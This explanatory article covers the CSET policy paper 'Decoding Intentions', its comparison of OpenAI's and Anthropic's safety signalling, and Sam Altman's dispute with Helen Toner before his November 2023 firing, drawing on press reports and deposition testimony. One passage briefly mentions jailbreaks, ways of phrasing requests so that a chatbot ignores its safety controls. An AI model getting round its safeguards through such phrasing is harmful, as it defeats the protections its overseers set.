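# Helen Toner's "Decoding Intentions" paper and her dispute with Sam Altman before the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

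## What did the paper say about OpenAI and Anthropic?

*Decoding Intentions*, a policy paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, is about how governments and companies can make their promises about artificial intelligence believable. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, published it in October 2023, when Toner was a director of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. One passage compared OpenAI's conduct with that of its rival Anthropic and was more favourable to Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected. On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, including Toner, voted to fire him. He returned within five days under a deal that removed Toner from the board.

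### OpenAI's board and Anthropic's origins

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would build safe and beneficial AI with money from donations. Within a few years they realised that the computing would cost far more than donors could supply. After Musk left in 2018, they created a for-profit subsidiary, which began raising billions of dollars from investors, including $1 billion from Microsoft. The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary. Each director owed a duty to "humanity, not OpenAI investors", according to the company's website (quoted in New York Times, 2023, *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*).

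The board's strongest means of acting on that duty was dismissal. It could fire the chief executive, and the bylaws let a majority of directors remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Dewey Murdick, CSET's director, told Axios (2023) that Altman had often cited the board's power to fire him as a reason for governments to feel reassured. Murdick counted the arrangement as a costly signal, the paper's central idea. A costly signal is a statement or action that shows intent because the sender loses something by sending it, or will lose something by going back on it. Axios published the interview ten days after the firing, and Murdick left open whether the signal had been worth anything.

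OpenAI's board had six members in October 2023, so four votes made a majority. Three members worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were the independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Toner. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had left the board earlier in 2023, and the remaining directors had not agreed on replacements.

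Toner joined OpenAI's board in late 2021, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, invited her to take over his seat. She co-wrote the paper as part of her job at CSET, which studies the security implications of new technologies and advises policymakers on them. She had been CSET's director of strategy since 2019 and later became its interim executive director. Open Philanthropy, where she had worked earlier, had provided $55 million over five years to set CSET up.

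In 2021 a senior scientist at OpenAI left with a group of other researchers to start Anthropic. Three people told the New York Times that the group had first gone to OpenAI's board to try to push Altman out, according to a passage from the newspaper that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. By the autumn of 2023 Anthropic was OpenAI's biggest rival. "Decoding Intentions" therefore touched on an old quarrel as well as a commercial rivalry when it compared the two companies' commitment to safety, whether or not that was intended.

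### Costly signals

Imbrie and his co-authors took up an old problem in the study of international relations. A government may sincerely intend to use a new weapon with restraint, but its rivals know that it would make the same promise if it were bluffing. Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, starts *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* from the premise that people cannot credibly reveal what they privately know or intend when others can see that they have a reason to mislead. War can result when no credible signal is possible.

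A price helps because a bluffer would be less willing to pay it. The price may be political, reputational or monetary, in the definition that CSET gives in the paper's executive summary, and it falls on the sender who backs down or fails to deliver. Scholars had long worked with two kinds of costly signal, tying hands and sunk costs. Quek added installment costs and reducible costs, and the paper applies all four to AI:

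- Tying hands means making a commitment in front of an audience, at home or abroad, that can hold the sender to it. A government might declare that a human will always take part in decisions about launching nuclear weapons.
- With sunk costs, the sender pays at the outset, for example by building facilities in which to test AI systems.
- Installment costs fall due after the sender has made the commitment. A company that promises to monitor incidents involving its AI systems in real time has to go on paying for the monitoring.
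- Reducible costs also come up front, but the sender can offset them over time, depending on what it does next. The paper's examples include investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret.

The categories differ in when the sender bears the costs and whether its later behaviour changes them. A state that has tied its hands is penalized only if it breaks its word, whereas one that has taken on installment costs bears them by keeping its word. That difference matters for the paper's treatment of Anthropic.

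"Decoding Intentions" contains three case studies. One concerns military AI and autonomous weapons, where the signals pass mainly between major powers. Another examines how the United States government promotes "democratic AI", meaning AI that respects human rights, civil liberties and privacy. Imbrie and colleagues warn that this campaign could strain relations with partners who do not share those principles and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. The remaining case study, which includes OpenAI and Anthropic, covers private companies and the release of large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

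### A paper for policymakers

Most of "Decoding Intentions" is about states. The executive summary opens with the question of how policymakers can reveal and assess intentions, and its historical example is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The paper's main practical recommendation is that officials include costly signals in tabletop exercises and in talks with allies and competitors, so that each side is less likely to misread the other in a crisis. "Decoding Intentions" also warns that signaling through openness involves a trade-off, since disclosure can conflict with privacy and security.

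CSET also published a one-page *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, which names neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Two of its six lessons concern companies. One is that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments, and the other is that public and private messages can reinforce each other. Murdick likewise told Axios that the authors were "primarily looking at government entities" and had included a case on corporate signalling by OpenAI, Anthropic and others. As head of the institution that published the paper, he had a reason to play down the part that had caused trouble, but the summaries support his description. Daniels, too, went on to write about governments, in a December 2023 op-ed for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on signalling and the Biden administration's executive order on AI. CSET's notice *Costly signaling* (2023) lists the op-ed alongside the original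 report.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern more bluntly called the passage "an inoffensive page in a paper no one read" in a comment that Willison (2023) reposted on the day of Altman's return. Gwern was arguing that Altman had used the page as a pretext, which is a reason to be more cautious about the word "inoffensive" than about the remark on length.

CSET dates the paper only to October 2023, but it was out by the 26th, when CSET (2023) listed it among new reports in its newsletter. Writing about companies like OpenAI was an ordinary part of Toner's job. The same newsletter also included a second report with her as lead author, on managing the risks of the most advanced AI systems, and an article she had co-written on regulating them.

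Neither the executive summary nor the one-page version mentions Toner's seat on OpenAI's board. Think tanks often put such disclosures in the authors' biographies or the endnotes, so the full report may have included one.

### What the authors wrote about OpenAI

"Decoding Intentions" first presents OpenAI and Anthropic favorably, as examples of leading AI developers "going beyond public statements" to show that they mean to develop the technology responsibly. For OpenAI, it cites the system card for GPT-4, the model the company released in March 2023. A system card is a document, published with an AI model, that describes the model's risks and the safety tests done on it. For Anthropic, it cites the company's decision to delay the release of its chatbot, Claude.

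"Decoding Intentions" briefly praises the GPT-4 system card, reporting that researchers who wanted to understand the model's risks had received it well. That approval is the researchers', but Imbrie and colleagues also give OpenAI some credit by choosing the card as an example of a company doing more than talk. Of the four kinds of signal, the card comes closest to tying hands. Their example of a company tying its hands is the release of key information about an advanced model, including its performance and dangerous capabilities.

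"Decoding Intentions" judges that the card "appears to have been less successful" as a wider signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the company's other actions overshadowed it, above all the release of ChatGPT four months earlier. The authors argue that a careful document could not undo the impression that a hugely popular product had already made. They are not accusing OpenAI of publishing a safety document and then acting against it, since ChatGPT came first.

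"Decoding Intentions" also partly defends OpenAI. The company had intended ChatGPT as a fairly inconspicuous "research preview". The model inside it, GPT-3.5, was less advanced than GPT-4, and OpenAI's other customers were already using it widely. This is "presumably" why the company saw no need to carry out or publish safety testing in the same detail, which is a charitable guess about its reasoning.

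The authors then write that ChatGPT's success created a sense of urgency inside the large technology firms. Competitors that feared falling behind tried to speed up or get around their internal safety and ethics reviews. Google, for instance, created a "green lane" to release products sooner. The authors support their account of these events with endnotes, so the events are reported facts. The claim that they were a major effect of ChatGPT's release is the authors' own causal claim.

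In the next sentence, the most damaging for OpenAI, "Decoding Intentions" says the outcome seems "strikingly similar" to a race to the bottom, which OpenAI and other developers had said they wished to avoid. In such a race, each developer cuts back on safety because it expects the others to do so and does not want to fall behind. The paper describes OpenAI's competitors as the ones cutting corners, and it hedges the comparison with "seems", but it still suggests that one of OpenAI's own products had worked against an aim the company had set for itself. This is the paper's own assessment, and it is hard to read as anything other than criticism.

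"Decoding Intentions" says OpenAI had "also drawn criticism" over copyright, the labour conditions of data annotators (the workers who label and rate material used to train AI models), and jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request so that a chatbot ignores its safety controls. The paper reports these criticisms without saying whether they are justified, but they contribute to its description of the overall picture as "muddled".

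The authors conclude that actions nobody designed as a message can drown out the signals a company sends on purpose. This applies a lesson from the executive summary, that not all signals are intentional, to the private sector, and it explains why ChatGPT takes up so much room in a discussion of a system card. In their account, OpenAI expected ChatGPT's launch to be quiet, and the example illustrates their point only if the consequences were unintended. In *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, The Decoder, an AI news site, described the paper as accusing OpenAI of deliberately fuelling the hype about AI, which is nearly the opposite of what the authors wrote.

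### What they wrote about Anthropic

Anthropic could have released a version of Claude earlier, but it waited until another company had put out a product of similar ability. By waiting, the authors write, it showed its willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". In this sentence, which The Decoder quoted in full when it covered the dispute, the authors explain what was good about Anthropic's decision by describing what had followed from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT.

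"Decoding Intentions" classifies Anthropic's delay as a signal sent through installment costs, defined in that passage as fixed costs that the sender cannot offset over time. The executive summary defines them slightly differently, as costs the sender pays in the future instead of the present. The delay fits both definitions, because Anthropic gave up revenue that it might have earned in the months after its decision and could not get those months back. This would have been an expensive step for a company that was only pretending to care about safety, so the authors write that the delay "enhanced the credibility" of Anthropic's commitments.

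"Decoding Intentions" says that Anthropic wanted to promote industry norms and shared expectations about responsible development, not to recoup the lost revenue through a larger market share later. The paper states this without qualification, although a company's motives are hard to see from outside and are what costly signals are supposed to help an observer infer. Its discussion of OpenAI, by contrast, uses "appears", "presumably" and "seems".

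Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since given much the same account. On a 2026 podcast reported by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he said the company had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and held it back to avoid setting off a race. He added that Anthropic lost its lead in the market as a result. Amodei is not a neutral source on his own company's motives, but his account matches the paper's on the sequence of events and on what Anthropic gave up by waiting.

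Anthropic released Claude by invitation only in March 2023, the same week as GPT-4, according to *AI Spring?* (2023), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Anthropic's delay therefore ended at almost the same time as OpenAI published its system card. *Decoding Intentions* judged that the card had fallen short as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety and that the delay had succeeded as a signal of Anthropic's. Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

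## What did Altman object to, and did he try to have Toner removed?

Metz, Mickle and Isaac first reported the quarrel over the paper in the New York Times, in the week Altman returned to OpenAI. They had seen an email in which Altman complained to colleagues about Toner. They and other reporters relied mostly on anonymous sources for what he did next. Sworn testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit Elon Musk brought against Altman and OpenAI in 2024, has since backed up parts of those reports. A jury in Oakland heard the case in the spring of 2026.

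Altman acknowledges trying to remove a director from the board, according to a person familiar with his thinking. He and the directors who fired him disagree about whether he lied to other directors while doing so.

### The email

A few weeks before the firing, Altman met Toner to discuss the paper. In an email, he complained that it seemed to criticise OpenAI's efforts to keep its technology safe while praising Anthropic's approach. He told colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous to the company, especially because the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI over the data used to build its technology. The commission was also investigating whether OpenAI had published false information through its chatbot, according to Fortune (2023).

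Altman objected both to the criticism itself and to the fact that a board member had written it. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. That argument would apply even if the criticism were mild and entirely accurate. In the passages that Metz and colleagues quote from the email, Altman doesn't dispute any fact in the paper.

Toner defended "Decoding Intentions" as an academic paper about how hard it is for the public to understand the intentions of countries and companies that develop AI. Altman wrote that he did not feel he and Toner were "on the same page on the damage of all this". Charles Duhigg reported in the New Yorker in December 2023 that Toner later apologised to the board for failing to anticipate how people might perceive the paper.

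"Reprimanded" was an odd word for Altman to use about Toner, because OpenAI's board supervised him and he had no power to discipline its members. To remove her, he would have had to persuade her to resign or get enough directors to vote her out.

Senior leaders at OpenAI, including Ilya Sutskever, later discussed whether to remove Toner. Metz and colleagues attributed this to one person involved in the conversations, so in November 2023 it was less well sourced than anything in the email.

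### What Altman told the other directors

In the same New Yorker article, Duhigg wrote that Altman approached other directors one at a time about replacing Toner. When those directors discussed these conversations with each other, some felt that he had misrepresented them as supporting her removal. A person familiar with the board's discussions told Duhigg that Altman played directors off against each other by lying about what the others thought, and that he had done such things for years. The Decoder repeated the allegation in its summary of the article.

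The New York Times published a more specific account the same month. People with knowledge of the conversations said Altman had called other directors and told them that Tasha McCauley wanted Toner off the board. When directors asked McCauley about this, she said it was false. An OpenAI spokeswoman said Altman remembered the conversations differently.

In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey identified Sutskever as the person who had heard the claim. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who believes that the board was right to fire Altman, summarises her reporting in *OpenAI #12*. By his account, Altman falsely told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board because of the paper. Al-Sibai, in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, reports that Hagey's account came from her book about Altman, for which she had interviewed dozens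 of insiders. Sutskever later testified that he had not spoken to Hagey for her article, so she must have learned of the conversation some other way.

The press accounts differ on how many people Altman misrepresented. Duhigg wrote of several directors, while the New York Times and Hagey named only McCauley. The reporters may have shared sources, since few people knew what the directors had told each other in private. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than independent confirmation would be.

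Lawyers in the Musk case questioned McCauley about the episode in a sworn pretrial deposition in 2025. Heath (2026) published excerpts in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* after the court unsealed them. A lawyer listed several incidents and asked McCauley whether each was among those that led the board to fire Altman. She answered "Yes" when asked about Altman's "misrepresentation" that she had said Toner should "obviously" leave the board.

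McCauley's answer is strong evidence about whether she wanted Toner to go, since nobody knows that better than she does. It is weaker evidence of what Altman said, because on Hagey's account he was talking to Sutskever, and McCauley would have had to hear about it afterwards. The lawyer also supplied the word "misrepresentation", and McCauley only agreed to it. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner made the same kind of accusation on a podcast that year, saying Altman lied to other directors to push her out. She would also have had to rely on what those directors told her.

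Jurors watched parts of McCauley's videotaped deposition in May 2026. In the testimony that The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported, she spoke more generally of having "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", but that does not settle what happened in this conversation.

### Sutskever's testimony

Apart from Altman, Sutskever is the person best placed to know. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, briefly asked him about the paper in a deposition on 1 October 2025, nearly two years after the events (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

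Eddy began with Toner's connections to Anthropic. Sutskever knew vaguely that Toner had once been associated with Open Philanthropy. He agreed that Holden Karnofsky, whose seat on OpenAI's board Toner had taken, was married to Daniela Amodei, and that she and her brother Dario both worked at Anthropic. Eddy then asked about the paper. Sutskever could not recall what its criticism of OpenAI was, but he recalled that it praised Anthropic. He said he had found it "a strange thing for her to do". When Eddy asked whether it had been appropriate for a director, Sutskever said he had thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate".

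Sutskever also confirmed that he had discussed, at least with Altman, the prospect of Toner being asked to leave. When Eddy asked what they had said, Sutskever did not remember the specifics. Asked whether he had supported removing Toner or asking her to leave, he answered, "At least at one point, I expressed support."

This is sworn testimony to what the New York Times had learned from a single anonymous participant. It also shows that Altman was not the only one who disliked the paper. Sutskever thought it was close to improper, but he still voted to fire Altman within weeks.

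The exchange does not resolve the dispute about McCauley, because Eddy did not ask whether Altman had mentioned her. As OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy had little reason to ask. Sutskever's answers that helped OpenAI warrant some caution, because he still held a financial interest in the company and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. He was hardly protecting Altman, though, since earlier in the deposition he confirmed that in 2023 he had written a memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

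Sutskever's support for removing Toner is puzzling given his other answers. He testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Toner was one of the directors he would need for that majority. He may have changed his mind about her after the argument over the paper. Or he may have agreed with Altman to hide that he was considering his removal, since he withheld his memo from Altman because he feared Altman would make the discussions about him "disappear". Sutskever's phrase, "expressed support", is consistent with either explanation.

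### Altman's account

The best-known account of Altman's side, published in the New Yorker, is second-hand. A person familiar with his perspective told Duhigg that Altman admitted being "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director, but denied that Altman had tried to manipulate the board. The Decoder attributed the word "ham-fisted" directly to Altman, which Duhigg did not do. According to its summary, Altman saw the discussions as a "very normal and healthy boardroom debate" and thought that some directors were inexperienced and found their responsibilities intimidating.

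Altman spoke publicly about the matter in March 2024, when he rejoined the board. He wrote in a statement that he had believed a former director "was harming OpenAI through some of their actions" (reprinted in full in Mowshowitz 2024, *OpenAI: The Board Expands*). He said he should have handled the situation "with more grace and care" and apologised. He said much the same on a call with reporters.

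Altman did not name the director, but Toner is the obvious candidate. He apologized for how he treated her, but he did not withdraw his belief that she had harmed the company or admit to misleading anyone. Mowshowitz suspects that Altman had some harm other than the paper in mind and used the paper as an excuse. The email supports the simpler reading that he meant the paper itself, since he told colleagues at the time that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI.

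At the trial in May 2026, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, put a broader accusation to Altman. Molo listed Sutskever, McCauley, Toner and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and instead blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, in testimony that KEYT also reported.

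That denial concerns intent, so Altman could still have told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner out, and believed it. McCauley might, for instance, have criticised the paper, and Altman might have read too much into her remarks. Neither has described such a conversation, but it would make their denials compatible. If she said nothing of the kind, his explanation is much harder to accept.

### The votes

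Altman needed four votes on the six-member board to remove Toner. He had his own and almost certainly that of Greg Brockman, who quit in solidarity when the board fired Altman. Toner would presumably have voted to stay, so Altman needed two of the other three members, Sutskever, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

With Sutskever's support, if it was sincere, three board members would have favored removing Toner. D'Angelo was unlikely to join them, because Altman had suggested a few months earlier that D'Angelo leave the board. Toner described that episode in her deposition, parts of which Heath published. D'Angelo's company, Quora, ran Poe, a product that gave users access to AI models from OpenAI and its competitors. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to say that this conflict of interest had grown too large.

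Toner objected. She testified that the directors had already agreed that a conflict became unacceptable when someone was closely involved with a company training its own advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's. Quora was not doing that. Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo's dual role as customer and director was creating communication difficulties inside OpenAI. Toner urged Altman to raise the problem with D'Angelo before going any further. He agreed, and the matter seemed to go away. She said she later learned that Altman had never tried to resolve it with D'Angelo and had complained only that Poe used Anthropic's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove a director who had become more active in overseeing the company. This is her interpretation of their motives. She gave it under oath, and Altman also tried to remove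 her.

D'Angelo was unlikely to support removing Toner, so McCauley was the most likely fourth vote. If Sutskever believed that McCauley wanted Toner out, he would have had reason to think the decision was nearly settled. This would explain why Altman misreported McCauley's opinion, if he did. It is an inference from the vote count, and Altman may not have been thinking this way.

Toner's departure would also have made it easier for Altman to win board votes. With five directors left, he and Brockman would have needed one ally for a majority instead of two, and the board could not have tied if everyone voted. This mattered for filling the board's vacancies. The directors had vetted four candidates for one seat without agreeing on any, Metz and colleagues reported, and the stalemate had hardened the divide separating Altman and Brockman from the other directors.

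Toner gave her side of that stalemate in her deposition. The board had considered several AI safety specialists, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Toner agreed with a lawyer's suggestion that Altman had dragged his feet, and testified that he generally proposed people with "more of a commercial startup background".

In the November 2023 comment that Willison reposted, the essayist Gwern argued that the whole purpose of removing Toner was to control the board. Gwern wrote that expelling her would have given Altman a temporary majority, which Altman could have used to appoint her replacement and then more directors who agreed with him, until the majority was permanent.

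Removing Toner would have protected Altman if he had then filled one seat with an ally. Until then, Sutskever, McCauley and D'Angelo would still have had three votes out of five, enough to fire him. The appointment would have brought the board back to six members and left those three one vote short.

Gwern inferred a motive from the vote count and Altman's long experience of company boards. No document or testimony from the case shows that Altman had this plan, and in his email he gave a different reason for his anger. Altman would also have needed to win over at least one of the other three directors. Sutskever was the most likely to support him, but had been thinking about replacing him for a year. Gwern allowed for this by referring to the votes that Altman "(thought he) had".

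Toner's testimony about D'Angelo gives the theory some support, because it suggests an earlier attempt to remove an inconvenient director on weak grounds. But the history of the board's vacancies counts against it. Mowshowitz, who also thinks Altman wanted control, points out that the board once had nine members, five of them loyal to Altman, not counting Sutskever. Altman let three of those allies leave without replacing them. If he had been determined to get a permanent majority, he could have secured one then without removing anybody.

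## Was the objection justified?

The release dates and Anthropic's own account mostly support the comparison of ChatGPT and Claude in "Decoding Intentions." Altman had a stronger case that Toner, as an OpenAI director, should not have put her name to it, though that is debatable.

### Was the comparison fair?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about three and a half months before GPT-4 and Claude came out in the same week. That order fits the paper's claim that Anthropic let another company go first.

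ChatGPT put pressure on competitors almost immediately. By mid-December 2022, a CSET newsletter had linked to an article titled "How Google Got Smoked by ChatGPT". The newsletter also reported that people in the industry expected GPT-4 as soon as 2023. OpenAI's rivals therefore already had some reason to hurry, and ChatGPT probably intensified a race that was already under way.

Anthropic explained why it had held Claude back in *Core views on AI safety*, posted on 8 March 2023, seven months before the paper came out. It wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had put safety research ahead of public release. It said it had since started deploying Claude because the gap between the model and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. It also wrote that it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable, so as not to speed up progress.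 Anthropic had an interest in looking responsible, but it can't have written this with the quarrel at OpenAI in mind.

When Anthropic shared the essay on an online forum, one reader took its reference to a narrower gap to mean that Claude was still slightly ahead of anything the public could use. If so, Anthropic did not quite wait for a product of similar ability, though "Decoding Intentions" says it did.

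Fear of starting a race also explains only part of the delay. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Dario Amodei said in his 2026 podcast interview that once another company had released a chatbot, Anthropic concluded that the arms race had begun and that it could release its own. Claude came out more than three months later, and Anthropic may have spent that time on ordinary product work.

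Altman could fairly have complained that "Decoding Intentions" judged the two companies by different standards. It weighed OpenAI's system card against the company's other conduct, but gave Anthropic credit for a single decision. By the time the paper was published, Anthropic was releasing commercial models quickly. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Claude* lists Claude 2 on 11 July 2023 and a faster, cheaper model, Claude Instant 1.2, on 9 August. Altman did not make this complaint in the published parts of his email.

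### Was the delay a costly signal?

Delay is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would not have delayed. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this. Being believed is worth 10 to any company, and a company delays if it would lose less than 10 by doing so.

| Product | Company | Cost of delay | Net gain from delaying | Does it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Sincere | 6 | 4 | Yes |
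| Ready | Insincere | 14 | −4 | No |
| Unready | Sincere | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| Unready | Insincere | 2 | 8 | Yes |

If the product is ready, each company might lose sales worth 14 by delaying. The sincere company values the extra time for safety research and the slower race, and if those are worth 8 to it, its net loss is 6. Only the sincere company delays, so anyone who sees a delay can infer sincerity. If the product isn't ready, neither company loses much by waiting, so a delay is not evidence of sincerity.

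An outside observer usually doesn't know whether the product was ready. Suppose the observer thinks the company is as likely to be sincere as not, and that the product had a 70% chance of being ready in either case. A sincere company always delays, while an insincere one delays only when the product isn't ready, which is 30% of the time. Seeing a delay should then raise the observer's confidence in the company's sincerity from 50% to about 77%, a real gain in credibility but well short of proof.

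The evidence suggests that Claude was ready enough for the delay to be expensive. Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive". A critic in the forum discussion of Anthropic's essay lends this some support. The critic thought that word of Claude's abilities had reached OpenAI's employees, and put about 30% on the hypothesis that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude. If this guess is right, Claude was already impressive in 2022, and the delay was costly to Anthropic but did not prevent a race. Another participant replied that releasing ChatGPT was still OpenAI's choice. Amodei claims only that the world "gained a few months".

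The delay is also hard to call a signal because a signal needs an audience. Anthropic made its choice in 2022, and its March 2023 essay gives it only two sentences. If the company did not expect credit for waiting, it was more likely to be sincere, since a bluffer gains nothing from a sacrifice that nobody sees. But outsiders then had to take Anthropic's word for what it had given up, and a company gives up almost nothing by describing a past sacrifice. "Decoding Intentions" was justified in saying that the delay made Anthropic's commitments more credible, but not in presenting the company's motive as a fact.

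Anthropic's later conduct is mixed evidence. In February 2026 it removed a binding commitment to halt development under certain conditions, citing competition and the absence of federal regulation, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026). AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, as saying that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Six weeks later, Anthropic withheld its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. It gave selected partners access so that defenders could prepare first, according to *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work on new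 models over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip". None of these events shows that "Decoding Intentions" misread the evidence available in 2023. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the same four kinds of costly signal to the United States government and describes what it calls the type shift problem: a signal that would be credible if the sender's aims were fixed can fail because those aims may change. Anthropic may have been sincere in 2022 and less willing to hold back once far more money was at stake.

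### Should a director have published it?

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and its directors owe it duties of care and loyalty. Delaware courts hold nonprofit directors to standards developed for businesses. *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024), by the corporate law firm Foley & Lardner, explains that care means being reasonably informed when making decisions, and loyalty means putting the corporation's interests ahead of one's own. On this definition, a director can criticise the company without being disloyal. To prove Toner disloyal, Altman would have needed to show that she was serving some interest of her own, such as her standing as a researcher or her ties to people at Anthropic.

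OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, raised those ties, through Open Philanthropy and Holden Karnofsky, when she questioned Ilya Sutskever in 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever's lawyer objects that the questions are irrelevant and a waste of time, and Eddy answers that they relate to the firing. The ties are real, but they are personal and professional, and Eddy's questions did not establish that Toner stood to gain from Anthropic's success. By Toner's account, the directors had applied a rule to Adam D'Angelo about close involvement with a company training competing language models, and that rule did not cover her.

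Sutskever also testified that the board discussed merging with Anthropic and putting Dario Amodei in charge (Sun, 2025, *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details*), which makes the paper's praise for Anthropic look worse in hindsight. But those talks took place after Altman's firing, so they are poor evidence of why Toner wrote what she did in October. When the companies' positions reversed in August 2026, Axios reported that Toner called OpenAI's pause a positive sign. Her comment came nearly three years after the dispute, but it doesn't suggest a fixed preference for Anthropic.

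The stronger case against publication doesn't depend on any personal interest. Readers may assume that a director knows more than she can say, so her criticism does more damage than the same words from another academic. It can also help a direct rival recruit staff and win customers. In online arguments after the firing, one critic of Toner said that no board would tolerate public criticism from one of its members. The critic argued that Toner sat on one of the few bodies that made decisions about AI safety, and that it was fair for her to give up the right to criticise OpenAI elsewhere in return.

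Altman's point about the Federal Trade Commission is weaker. The commission was investigating data and false statements, not competitors cutting corners. The paper's sentence on copyright, data workers and jailbreaks was closer to the subject of the investigation, but it only repeated other people's criticisms. Still, a chief executive whose company was under federal investigation could reasonably want his directors to be careful about what they published, or at least to warn him first.

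The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) are sceptical of directors in Toner's position more generally. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, they call such directors "agents without principals", because nobody outside the board can replace them and a mission as open-ended as OpenAI's gives no clear measure of their performance. These directors may do too much as well as too little. In July 2021 the independent board of Ben & Jerry's announced, over the objections of its parent company, Unilever, that it would not renew the licence of the firm selling its ice cream in Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the fight that followed, and in 2022 it gave the Israeli firm what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors had harmed the investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter apply this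 lesson to Altman's firing. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the article covers. A page in a think-tank paper is a far smaller act than a boycott, but it carries the same risk that a director will damage the organisation for the sake of the mission as she sees it.

Toner's defenders answer that OpenAI was a charity whose interests were not the same as those of its business. Its articles of incorporation give its purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most work) "benefits all of humanity". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, argues that building such a system is not itself the mission. If that is right, a director could serve the mission by praising a competitor's caution, even if OpenAI lost some sales. Someone who believes that the mission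 depends on OpenAI staying ahead would see the same praise as harmful, and much of the disagreement about Toner's conduct stems from these different views of the mission.

Lawyers disagree about how far directors may go in putting the mission first. Foley & Lardner doubts that the law lets them pursue humanity's interests to the exclusion of the subsidiary's investors and employees. Fried and Reiter, though sceptical, write that the directors' legal duties do not stop them from ranking the mission above profit. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, who specialise in nonprofit and tax law, warn in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that the business could subordinate the charity's purpose to making money if OpenAI fails to follow the rules for charities. None of them was writing about Toner's paper, but a director who can't criticise the business in public is a weaker safeguard against that danger.

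Toner wrote the paper in her other job, as a CSET researcher, and based its criticism of OpenAI on public events. A study of how AI companies signal their intentions could hardly have left out the maker of ChatGPT. As one of her defenders pointed out online, if she had covered OpenAI but withheld her criticism, readers would have had good reason to discount anything favourable she wrote about it. OpenAI had invited a working AI policy researcher onto its board and should have expected her to keep publishing.

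Practice at other organisations varies. An employee of one nonprofit told Toner's critic that the nonprofit encouraged its own people to criticise it publicly. Another commenter, who was about to join a charity's board, had first checked that the charity would accept continued public criticism. That precaution suggests that directors can't assume they have this freedom. If Toner had taken it, she and OpenAI would have avoided a quarrel. She could also have left the case study to her co-authors. In her later apology to the board, she conceded a practical mistake of this kind, but not that the analysis was wrong.

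Altman was therefore entitled to object. A chief executive may tell a director that she has hurt the company, and Sutskever, by then no ally of Altman's, also thought the paper close to improper. But Altman needed a better reason to ask her to resign. As a director, he could propose her removal, but a board loses its independence if the chief executive can push out members for criticising the company. If he thought she could no longer stay on the board, he should have put the case to all the directors together and let those who did not work for him decide.

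Objecting to the paper is different from misreporting a colleague's opinion, which Altman denies doing deliberately. Directors can't meet their duty of care if someone gives them false information about a decision in front of them, and Tasha McCauley's view of Toner's future on the board was important to anyone deciding how to vote. Even if the paper had been a serious breach of Toner's duties, that would not have justified Altman in misleading Sutskever about McCauley's view.

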